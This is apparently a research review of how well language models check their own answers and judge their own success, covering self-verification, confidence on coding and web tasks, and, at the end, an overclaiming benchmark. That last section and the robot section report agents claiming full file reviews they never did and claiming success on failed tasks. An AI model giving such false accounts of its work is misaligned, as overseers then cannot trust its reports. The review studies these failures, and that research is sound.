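These rates explain the collapse on graph colouring. GPT-4 coloured 16 of the 100 graphs correctly at the first attempt, but a judge that rejects 95.8% of right colourings would keep, on average, fewer than one of those 16. GPT-4 then had to replace the others using a prompt full of mistaken criticism, and after 15 rounds the system returned the last attempt, right or wrong. A sound verifier would have stopped at the first correct colouring. GPT-4's few acceptances didn't help either, because it accepted wrong colourings more often (6.5%) than right ones (4.2%).

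In most of the false rejections, GPT-4 invented a fact, typically by claiming that an edge joined two vertices of the same colour. It did this for 72 of the 100 correct colourings that the researchers constructed. Any complaint about a correct colouring is false, whereas a careless judge can point almost anywhere in a colouring with many bad edges and still reach the right verdict.

False acceptances probably caused more of the harm in Game of 24, where 95% of first answers were wrong. A judge with a 10.4% chance of accepting each wrong expression would accept at least one of 15 wrong expressions 81% of the time, assuming the rounds are independent, and the loop would then stop with a wrong answer.

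Even a perfect verifier can't select a correct answer that the model doesn't produce. If GPT-4 had a 16% chance per attempt of colouring each graph correctly, 15 attempts would solve 93% of the graphs. They actually solved 40%, so there must have been many graphs that GPT-4 almost never coloured correctly.

### A Game of 24 check by hand

One problem in the set gives the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, and GPT-4 proposed

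$$6 \div (1 \div 4)$$

Checking the answer takes two steps. The first is to do the arithmetic. Since $1 \div 4 = 0.25$ and $6 \div 0.25 = 24$, the value is right. The second is to compare the numbers used with the numbers given. The expression uses 6, 1 and 4, but the problem gives another 1, so the answer is wrong. A judge that does only the arithmetic would accept it. Multiplying the expression by the unused 1 would correct the answer.

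Even a sound verifier can reject a right answer. In one run, GPT-4 explained what was wrong with its previous attempt and then wrote the corrected expression, but the verifier could not parse the explanation and rejected the answer as malformed.

GPT-4's verdicts did not always match its own arithmetic. When it was asked for both a value and a verdict on correct expressions, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but judged only 79.1% to be correct. Its verdicts were right for 95.5% of random expressions but only 71% of the expressions it had written itself.

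When GPT-4 reasoned step by step to check answers, its verdicts on Game of 24 became 98.8% accurate, and the self-checking loop solved 32% of the problems instead of 3%, close to the 38% with a sound verifier. These verdicts took 17 times as much output. For this puzzle, checking was far easier for GPT-4 than solving, but only when it wrote out the check. On graph colouring, GPT-4 still rejected 60% of right answers even with step-by-step reasoning, and the loop solved none of the problems.

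### The generation-verification gap

Comparing a model's accuracy at checking with its accuracy at solving can be misleading, because a judge that gives every answer the same verdict can still score well, as in the hundred-task example. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much a judge's verdicts could improve the answers.

Let $f$ be the model that writes answers and $g$ the model that judges them, which may be the same. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the judge gives a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case the weight is 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Applying the weights produces a new distribution of answers:

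$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat u_g(x,y))$$

With $J$ for average accuracy, the generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the weighted answers minus the accuracy of the original ones:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\bigl(f[w(\hat u_g)]\bigr) - J(f)$$

If the attempts in the hundred-task example were all answers to one question, keeping only the 76 that the model accepted would raise accuracy from 30% to 35.5%, a gap of 5.5 points. A judge that accepted everything would leave accuracy at 30%, a gap of zero.

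The gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement. If $A_x$ is the accuracy on question $x$ before filtering and $A'_x$ the accuracy after it,

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{A'_x - A_x}{1 - A_x}\right]$$

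In the example this is 5.5/70, or about 8%.

They measured both quantities for Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had been pre-trained but not trained further. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and scored each answer once. With almost every way of asking for a verdict, the smallest models had no positive gap on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, even though they solved some of the problems. When the models explained their judgement before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute, but the absolute gap did not. When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's capability and shrank as the writer became more capable, because a better writer's mistakes are harder to spot.

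The gaps also depended on the type of task. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen-2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters answered 14% to 41% correctly, but their gaps stayed below one point. A model that does not know a fact has nothing to check its guess against. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, the Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters had gaps of about zero, even though a completed grid is easy to check. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved, from 8.8% to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suggest that even an easy check requires some ability to reason, and that training data contains far more examples of checking mathematics than of checking Sudoku.

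The trend with scale may not extend to reasoning models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) calculated a similar quantity, the judge's precision minus the solver's accuracy, for 37 models on nine tasks. Models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gained something from judging their own answers, but the reasoning models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families gained almost nothing.

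This may also be because a reasoning model has already checked its work, as Stav and colleagues suggested about Gemini Pro. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of answers from the two older families. Such phrases are only rough evidence of checking, but if they reflect it, a small gap does not show that checking is useless to a reasoning model.

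### Choosing among several answers

Selecting from a set of attempts is a practical test of the gap between checking and producing an answer. Selection accuracy can be no higher than pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Jain (2026), in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, gave models 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini had a right answer among its eight attempts on 54.7% of the problems and picked a right one on 41.9%. Jain calculates that this is 36% of the available gain over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its available gain.

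A stronger verifier from another model family raised the share of correct selections by 3.5 percentage points (three of 86 problems), and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems). The directions are plausible, but with so few problems the sizes of the changes are unreliable. Jain also reports that the more capable generator left the larger absolute shortfall. That comparison involves only two models, both the small, cheap versions in their families, so it cannot establish how the shortfall changes with capability.

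Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, tested whether more judging would close the shortfall. Two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, wrote 128 answers per problem for a set of mathematics, programming and puzzle problems, then scored them repeatedly. With the best scoring method, accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128, the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 answers was correct.

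To find out why, the researchers took every pair of one right and one wrong answer to the same problem. Let $p$ be the probability that the model scores the wrong answer at least as high as the right one. Averaged over pairs, $p$ is the ranking error, which is one minus AUROC except for the treatment of ties. It splits into two parts:

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If the model is equally likely to prefer either answer in a pair, $p$ is 0.5 and each term is 0.25. If it prefers the wrong answer every time, $p$ is 1, the variance is zero and the error is all bias. Scoring the answers more often and averaging the scores reduced the variance, but the bias soon stopped falling. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with enough repetition, bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error. The model would then rank some wrong answers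 above right ones almost every time, so asking it again would not help.

Scoring answers in random groups of four usually worked better than scoring them one at a time, apparently because seeing the alternatives helped the model tell right from wrong. The shortfall also appeared when a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did agent work on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. It made eight attempts at each task and compared summaries of them, but the success rate of its selections levelled off about 9 points below pass@8.

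### Recognising facts and reading passages

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that eight open models all learned to verify new facts before they could produce them. This contrasts with the near-zero gap on Natural Questions, which suggests that a model cannot check a fact it cannot recall. To control what the models had learned, they invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and trained the models on sentences stating them. At each stage, they asked a model to produce the answer, confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one. Later training on unrelated facts also impaired verification less than production.

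The same pattern appeared in commercial models with real facts. Asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. These figures overstate the difference, since guessing gets half of yes/no questions right and almost no scores, but the model's recognition is still useful. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model's verdicts on the two scores are independent. The model would accept only the right score 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. More reasoning effort did not eliminate the advantage of recognition over recall. The advantage was largest for facts with moderate coverage in the training data, since the models could neither recall nor recognise facts with very little coverage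 and could do both when coverage was high.

The difference from Song and colleagues' result probably lies in who proposes the answer. The experimenters supplied the wrong score in the basketball test, whereas the models judged their own answers on Natural Questions. A model's wrong answer is usually one it already rates as plausible, so recognition can help when a user brings a claim to the model but do little when the model reviews its own guess.

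Recognition can also fail where production succeeds. When Davidson and colleagues trained models to replace an old answer with a new one, the models began producing the new answer but still accepted the old one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a similar mistake with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question in a neighbouring week than a song chosen at random from the top ten.

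In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) gave two models a passage containing all the information they needed, so that the comparison didn't depend on memory. Each model answered a question about the passage and then judged its answer. The models were more accurate at answering than at judging on three of the four benchmarks. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. While judging, the models paid three to five times less attention to the passage than while answering, and very little to the proposed answer. Attention indicates how much each part of the input influences the output, so this may explain why judging was less accurate.

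*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports the same order of difficulty on multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The models tested accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they often missed small errors in solutions that were almost right. Explicit criteria improved their verdicts. On graph colouring, GPT-4 mainly made the opposite error of rejecting correct solutions, so whether a model tends to approve or reject depends on the model, the task and how it is asked.

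A model that judges answers less accurately than it produces them can still give useful verdicts. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and a judge accepts 81 of those and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. It gives 87 correct verdicts, fewer than the 90 it would give by accepting everything. But about 95% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 90% of all the answers, so the generation-verification gap is about 5 points. For filtering answers, this gap is a more useful measure than the judge's accuracy.

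### Whether better solving brings better checking

If solving and checking drew on the same ability, training a model to solve problems should also make it better at judging solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers. Before and after the training, they measured how well the models judged solutions written by another model.

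| Model | Accuracy at judging, before | Accuracy at judging, after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% |

One model stayed the same, one became worse and one improved. Chen and colleagues also followed the smallest model's judgements of its own answers during training and found no matching improvement there. Their conclusion that better generation does not bring better verification holds for the two smaller models, but the 7-billion-parameter model's gain of more than four points is an exception. (Training in the other direction, with rewards only for correct verdicts, did improve the models' solving.)

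Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training. The training made the models much better at solving problems, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers, which reduced the gain from self-checking. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 21 tasks and found only a weak correlation between how well they answered and how well they judged. A high benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a model can recognise its own failures.

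### Where checking is easier for the model

Across Lu and colleagues' nine tasks, the gain from judging varied roughly with what checking an answer involves. Gains were larger on school and competition mathematics, satisfiability and Sudoku than on commonsense, social science and graduate-level science questions, where confirming an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Judging also brought little gain on matrix multiplication, although the task is purely mechanical, because a model that checks a product by multiplying again repeats the original work. Even on the tasks with larger gains, models gained little from judging their own answers.

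Checking is most clearly easier than producing an answer when the check takes a few simple steps, the prompt contains all the necessary information, and the model writes the steps out. Satisfiability is the best example among the newer models. GPT-4's checks of Game of 24 and a large enough model's checks of small-scale Sudoku are also examples. The advantage disappears if the model can't do each step reliably, as happened with GPT-4 on graph colouring.

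Math problems with long solutions fall in between. When models choose among several attempts, they get part of the possible gain, but they consistently prefer some wrong solutions, even after judging them many times. For factual questions, checking is easier when someone else supplies the answer and the model has only partly learned the fact. Checking adds almost nothing when a model reviews its own guess. Giving the model the source passage should help, but Bandyopadhyay's two models often judged answers without reading it closely.

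Judging can also be easier than producing on some tasks that have no mechanical check. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) tested pragmatic competence, the ability to use language that suits its context, and found that many models were substantially better at judging whether language was appropriate than at producing appropriate language. Judging can therefore be easier for reasons other than a computational shortcut, and on tasks like this one only a direct test can show whether a model judges better than it produces.

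## Can an agent predict or recognise its own success on a long task?

A model checking a single answer can see the whole answer, but the outcome of a long task depends on dozens of actions and on files, databases or objects that the agent sees only in part. An agent may also have to judge its chances of success before starting, to decide whether to attempt the task, or halfway through, to decide whether to continue. Researchers have measured all of these judgements, mostly on programming tasks, where tests can show whether the work succeeded.

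### Estimates before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues, whose four estimators all predicted that the failed authentication patch would work, ran the same comparison in February 2026 on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Tasks in this benchmark require multi-file changes, averaging 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a separate instance of the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the attempt, this instance had the task description and could explore the code. Afterwards, it also had the finished patch. In a third condition, it was instructed to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

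| | True success rate | Estimate before the work | Estimate from finished patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate is too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. A team that merged every patch the ordinary review rated at 70% or higher would merge 72% of the failing patches. Answering "50%" every time would give a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), and every method did worse than that for every model. The best score was 0.26, from Opus 4.5 when it was looking for bugs.

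The next table gives the AUROC of the same estimates, with 95% confidence intervals where the authors report them.

| | Before the work | Finished patch | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

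For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews did, although the reviewers had strictly more information. The intervals overlap heavily, and most of them include chance level (0.5). The three models also worked on the same 100 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. It is safer to conclude only that seeing the finished patch did not clearly help.

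Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. The estimate before the work began was a 45% chance of success, and the main risk listed was that the agent would need the exact name of a setting in the underlying browser engine and had no outside reference for it. The reviewer of the finished patch went through its parts, judged the logic sound and estimated an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed. Any patch would have to include some name for the setting, so the presence of a name was not evidence that it was correct.

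Taking the lower of the two estimates reduced the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher gave that model an AUROC of 0.68, the best in the study, but made it more overconfident. With only 35 successes to rank, there is too little evidence to recommend either rule.

A further test on 25 tasks checked whether models favoured their own work. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so self-preference cannot be the main cause of their overconfidence.

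### Asking for bugs

In the ordinary review, reviewers had to judge whether the patch was correct, and they tended to list its good features. With the bug-finding prompt, the model's job was to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and report them before giving an estimate.

For example, one task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, required search results to include another identifier for each book. The patch, which failed, added one line to the list of fields that the search fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further, found that the code assembling the response would drop the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

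This prompt gave the best calibration of the three main methods for every model. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. The share of failed patches rated at 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. A review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23, because the reviewers took nearly twice as many steps.

When most patches fail, though, any prompt that lowers every estimate will improve calibration. Kaddour and colleagues checked whether their prompt did only this by comparing how far it lowered the estimates for failed and successful patches.

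| | Drop on failed patches | Drop on successful patches | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 12 points | 11 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 points | 5 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 8 points | 0.09 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered estimates about equally for good and bad patches, so it added no information. Mathematically rescaling the estimates from ordinary reviews reduced that model's calibration error to 0.01, far lower than the prompt did. The prompt seems to have helped the other two models find some real faults, since their estimates fell further for bad patches and AUROC rose. However, neither difference is statistically significant, so the evidence that looking for bugs adds information is limited to both models changing in the same direction and examples like the OpenLibrary patch.

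The bug-finding prompt also made the models less likely to agree on a wrong prediction. Before the work, all three models put the chance of success on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. Agreement among several overconfident models is therefore poor evidence that a patch works.

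### Deciding whether to start

An advance estimate matters most when a failed attempt does harm. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested such estimates in Llama, GPT and Claude models. The first experiment used the 1,140 short Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. The prompt told the model to estimate its chance of solving the task without solving it, and warned that failing later would be a very costly mistake. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the whole task before giving its estimate.

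Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning. Most were still better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell and AUROC tended to rise as general capability increased, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In the second experiment, the model acted as a contractor. It received nine offers in a row, each to solve one BigCodeBench task for $1, with a $1 penalty for a wrong solution. For each offer, it estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code passed. All of this stayed in its context, and its instructions were to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

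Barkan and colleagues built the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, arranged so that half the offers were solvable. Accepting every offer, declining every offer or choosing at random would therefore earn nothing on average. A perfect judge would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many offers and ended with profits of about zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer as its failures accumulated, reached the ideal rate of about half by the fifth offer, and began to make money. Its AUROC did not improve. It already had some ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, but it could profit from that ability only once it became more selective. Several other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. Even so, every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50% after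 about half its attempts had failed.

The models made bad decisions because their confidence estimates were inaccurate, not because they used those estimates badly. For each level of accumulated profit, the researchers looked for a confidence threshold above which the model accepted, and these thresholds correctly predicted almost all of its choices. The models were also somewhat risk-averse, so a small drop in stated confidence could cause a large drop in acceptances. These results are evidence that a model's stated probabilities are connected to what it does, so correcting them might improve its decisions as well as its reports.

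### Confidence while the work is under way

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten model configurations on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each one they asked it to estimate the likelihood that it would resolve the issue. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agent learned about the task. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

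Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates during the work, and theirs moved the other way.

| | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | Finished patch | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell in 97% of the Opus 4.5 runs and 71% of the GPT-5.2-Codex runs, a pattern the authors call "cold feet". These drops did not predict failure. For Opus 4.5, the average drop was larger in the runs that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points), so a rule that stopped a run when confidence fell would have stopped successful runs at least as readily as failing ones.

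The two studies took their estimates from different sources, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Barkan and colleagues used estimates from the acting model, which had its own reasoning and plans in context and could run code. Kaddour and colleagues gave the partial trajectory to a separate instance with read-only access and a prompt to look for signs of confusion. An outside evaluator given unfinished work and that prompt has good reason to doubt the work.

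The averages also cover different stages of the work. Kaddour and colleagues' checkpoints all fall before the end. In Barkan and colleagues' data, an agent's last estimate is reused for all the remaining steps once it submits its solution, so the later averages include more and more estimates from finished work. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers were also confident about finished work. For Opus 4.5, the average estimate rose from 17% three-quarters of the way through to 61% for the completed patch.

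The two studies also used different tasks and had no models in common. GPT-4o and the Sonnet models showed opposite trends under identical conditions, so a change of model alone can reverse the trend. SWE-bench Pro was also hard for the models that attempted it, which gave an observer more reason to doubt their success. Neither study asked the acting model and a separate instance the same question at the same points in the same runs, which would be needed to separate these explanations.

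The two studies agree better on discrimination. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the task because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail. Opus 4.5's AUROC fell from 0.62 at the one-quarter point to 0.52 at the later checkpoints. So for the Claude models in both studies, late mid-task estimates predicted the outcome less well than earlier ones, whether the average estimate rose or fell. By contrast, most of the OpenAI models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment improved step by step, and Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 in the other study.

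On web research tasks, models' confidence at the end of a run distinguished success from failure far better than in any of the coding studies. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five open-weight models for their confidence at every step while they searched for answers to hard questions. At the end of the run, the acting model's confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70.

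Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of approach during a run. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit switch to a new approach, and the average run had 8.5. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 85% when it opened the right man's page. The earlier figures applied to approaches it later abandoned. Across the runs, confidence was almost uncorrelated with the outcome before the last switch, but moderately correlated within five steps after it.

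The type of task probably explains part of the high final AUROC. An agent can check a candidate answer to such a question against each clue, but reading a patch does not show how it will behave when it runs. Differences in difficulty between questions may also contribute. For tasks like these, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway. They used only prompting, whereas *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training on task outcomes can produce a reliable early signal.

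### A household robot's belief in its success

Coding agents often cannot see the tests that decide whether they succeeded. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could look at the result. Four models controlled a simulated robot in a two-room home, using tools to look around, move, and grab and place objects. The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf, and the second was to swap the mug and the cube. To end a task, the model called a tool and recorded whether it believed it had succeeded. The researchers compared that belief with the state of the simulator.

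| | Success rate, putting away | Success rate, swapping | Swap runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 44.4% | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 16 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% | 66.2% | 320 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 75.5% | 306 |

DeepSeek reported success in every run, including about 75 failed swaps, so its false positive rate was 100% and its verdict gave no information beyond the base rate. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also reported success in some of the runs they failed. Claude never failed, so its results don't show whether it would have recognised a failure. The researchers ran DeepSeek and Qwen in heavily compressed form, which may have made them worse at judging their own success as well as at doing the task.

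Some runs failed because the model falsely believed at the start that it had already done the swap and refused to begin. The researchers counted a failure after ten requests. False beliefs could also affect later runs, because the robot stored each run in a searchable memory, labelled with the model's own judgement of whether it had succeeded. Qwen did slightly worse on the swap as its memory filled, and Shaji and colleagues suspect this happened because some failures were stored as successes. But memory slightly helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek.

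### Models released since mid-2026

The success rates in these studies are out of date. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports SWE-bench Pro scores of 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 22% to 35% in Kaddour and colleagues' sample. Higher success rates reduce overconfidence even if a model's estimates stay the same, so newer models need testing on tasks they still often fail.

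In November, *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested how fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, forecast their own scores. Its 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft, have time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents get some example cases, but hidden cases determine the score, which runs from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimate of the best achievable. After each run, the same model read the log and forecast its score on the hidden cases, with a range that should contain the true score 80% of the time. In the prompt, the researchers pointed out the difference between the example and hidden cases and asked for the main risk.

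All fourteen models overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. The smallest average error was 13 points and the largest, for Gemini 4 Argon, was 40. The 80% ranges contained the true score in only 55% of runs, and in 44% the score fell below the range. Cole and colleagues found estimates that the agents had made during the work in 89% of the logs, and these were too high by 25 points. So the acting agent and the later reader of its log made similar errors, though some of the estimates in the logs were results of the agent's own tests, not predictions.

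Most of the forecast error came from overestimating how well the solutions would work on new cases. Finished solutions scored 18 points higher on the example cases than on the hidden ones, but the models expected a difference of only 5.5. Two tasks, detecting faults in machine bearings and filling gaps in satellite images, tested the solutions on machines or regions that the examples did not cover. The models forecast scores of 75 to 82 on these tasks and got 24 to 33. In half of all runs, the models mentioned a risk that the work would not generalise, but their forecasts for those runs were just as inflated.

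Telling agents to check their changes did not improve their scores. Cole and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol an extra hour on 192 finished solutions to two of the tasks, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to validate every change on the example cases. The validation instruction made the agents more cautious, and they resubmitted the original unchanged in 18% of runs instead of 3%. In 80 of the 92 runs that made the solution worse, the score on the example cases had held steady or risen, so checking the same cases more carefully would not have revealed the damage.

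The forecasts were still useful for ranking attempts. Choosing one of eight attempts by its forecast captured 41% of the gain that a perfect choice would have brought, compared with 50% for choosing by the measured score on the example cases. Task selection may explain some of the overestimation. The benchmark's builders rejected tasks on which frontier agents already did well, so even a model with accurate expectations about ordinary engineering work would probably overestimate its scores here.

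Estimates that models make before starting work are also too high, but they still rank tasks usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each and then spent up to three weeks on them. After the researchers removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, 87 remained. The model's probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but it found nine.

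The AUROC was 0.71, but this figure is imprecise because it rests on nine successes, some of them on closely linked problems. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). The method also exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because the model chose the problems using its own estimates and the list will therefore contain many that it overrated. A mathematician could reasonably use such estimates to decide which problem to give the model first, but not to predict whether the model will solve it.

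Recent models differ in whether they overestimate or underestimate their own success. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then estimated their scores on hidden tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overestimated their scores by about 20 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently guessed too high. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than 10 points. Its average score was about 97%, which left little room to guess too high, so its low guesses may only reflect caution near the top of the scale. When the work went badly, its judgement was no better than Sol's. After trying to rebuild the PHP language, both models recognised that they had done poorly, but they guessed about 70% when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

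Some new models are also slow to recognise that they have finished. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had customer-service agents end each message with a tag for the stage of the task, then compared the tag with the stage implied by the state of the environment. GPT-5.5 was usually right once the task was complete but rarely right in the middle, when it tended to name a stage it had already passed. After the researchers stripped a formatting wrapper from its replies, GPT-6 Astra was always right in the middle but only 48% of the time at completion, when its wrong tags described the task as unfinished. Claude Opus 5 made similar errors at completion. These errors were most common before the customer had indicated the problem was solved, so the models may have been waiting for the customer's confirmation rather than misjudging their own work.

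## How far can an agent's final report be trusted?

The estimates in the previous section concerned results, such as whether a patch would pass its tests. In a final report, an agent also describes what it did, so it can overstate its work (an overclaim) as well as report a false success. A reader can detect an overclaim from the trajectory alone, but would have to check the customer's account to discover that a refund announced by a customer-service agent never happened.

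### Reviews that skip files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether agents misreport their work. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, published in September 2026, has five scenarios in which a coding agent reviews between 100 and 519 files and writes a one-page brief. Three involve code (a security audit, an infrastructure review and a decision on whether to release a payments service). The other two involve a software team's backlog and a collection of mathematical proofs. The prompts ask agents to report how they scoped the review and don't pressure them to hide anything.

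To measure coverage, the researchers listed every line of text that occurs in only one file. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the output of a tool call. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. It sorted the incomplete reviews by whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or explicitly claimed to have read files it never opened.

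Each of the twelve models did 20 runs per scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. The table gives percentages of all runs.

| | All files touched | Gap admitted | Gap unmentioned | False claim of full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
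| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| Four open-weight models | 39 | 15 | 8 | 38 |
| All 1,140 runs | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

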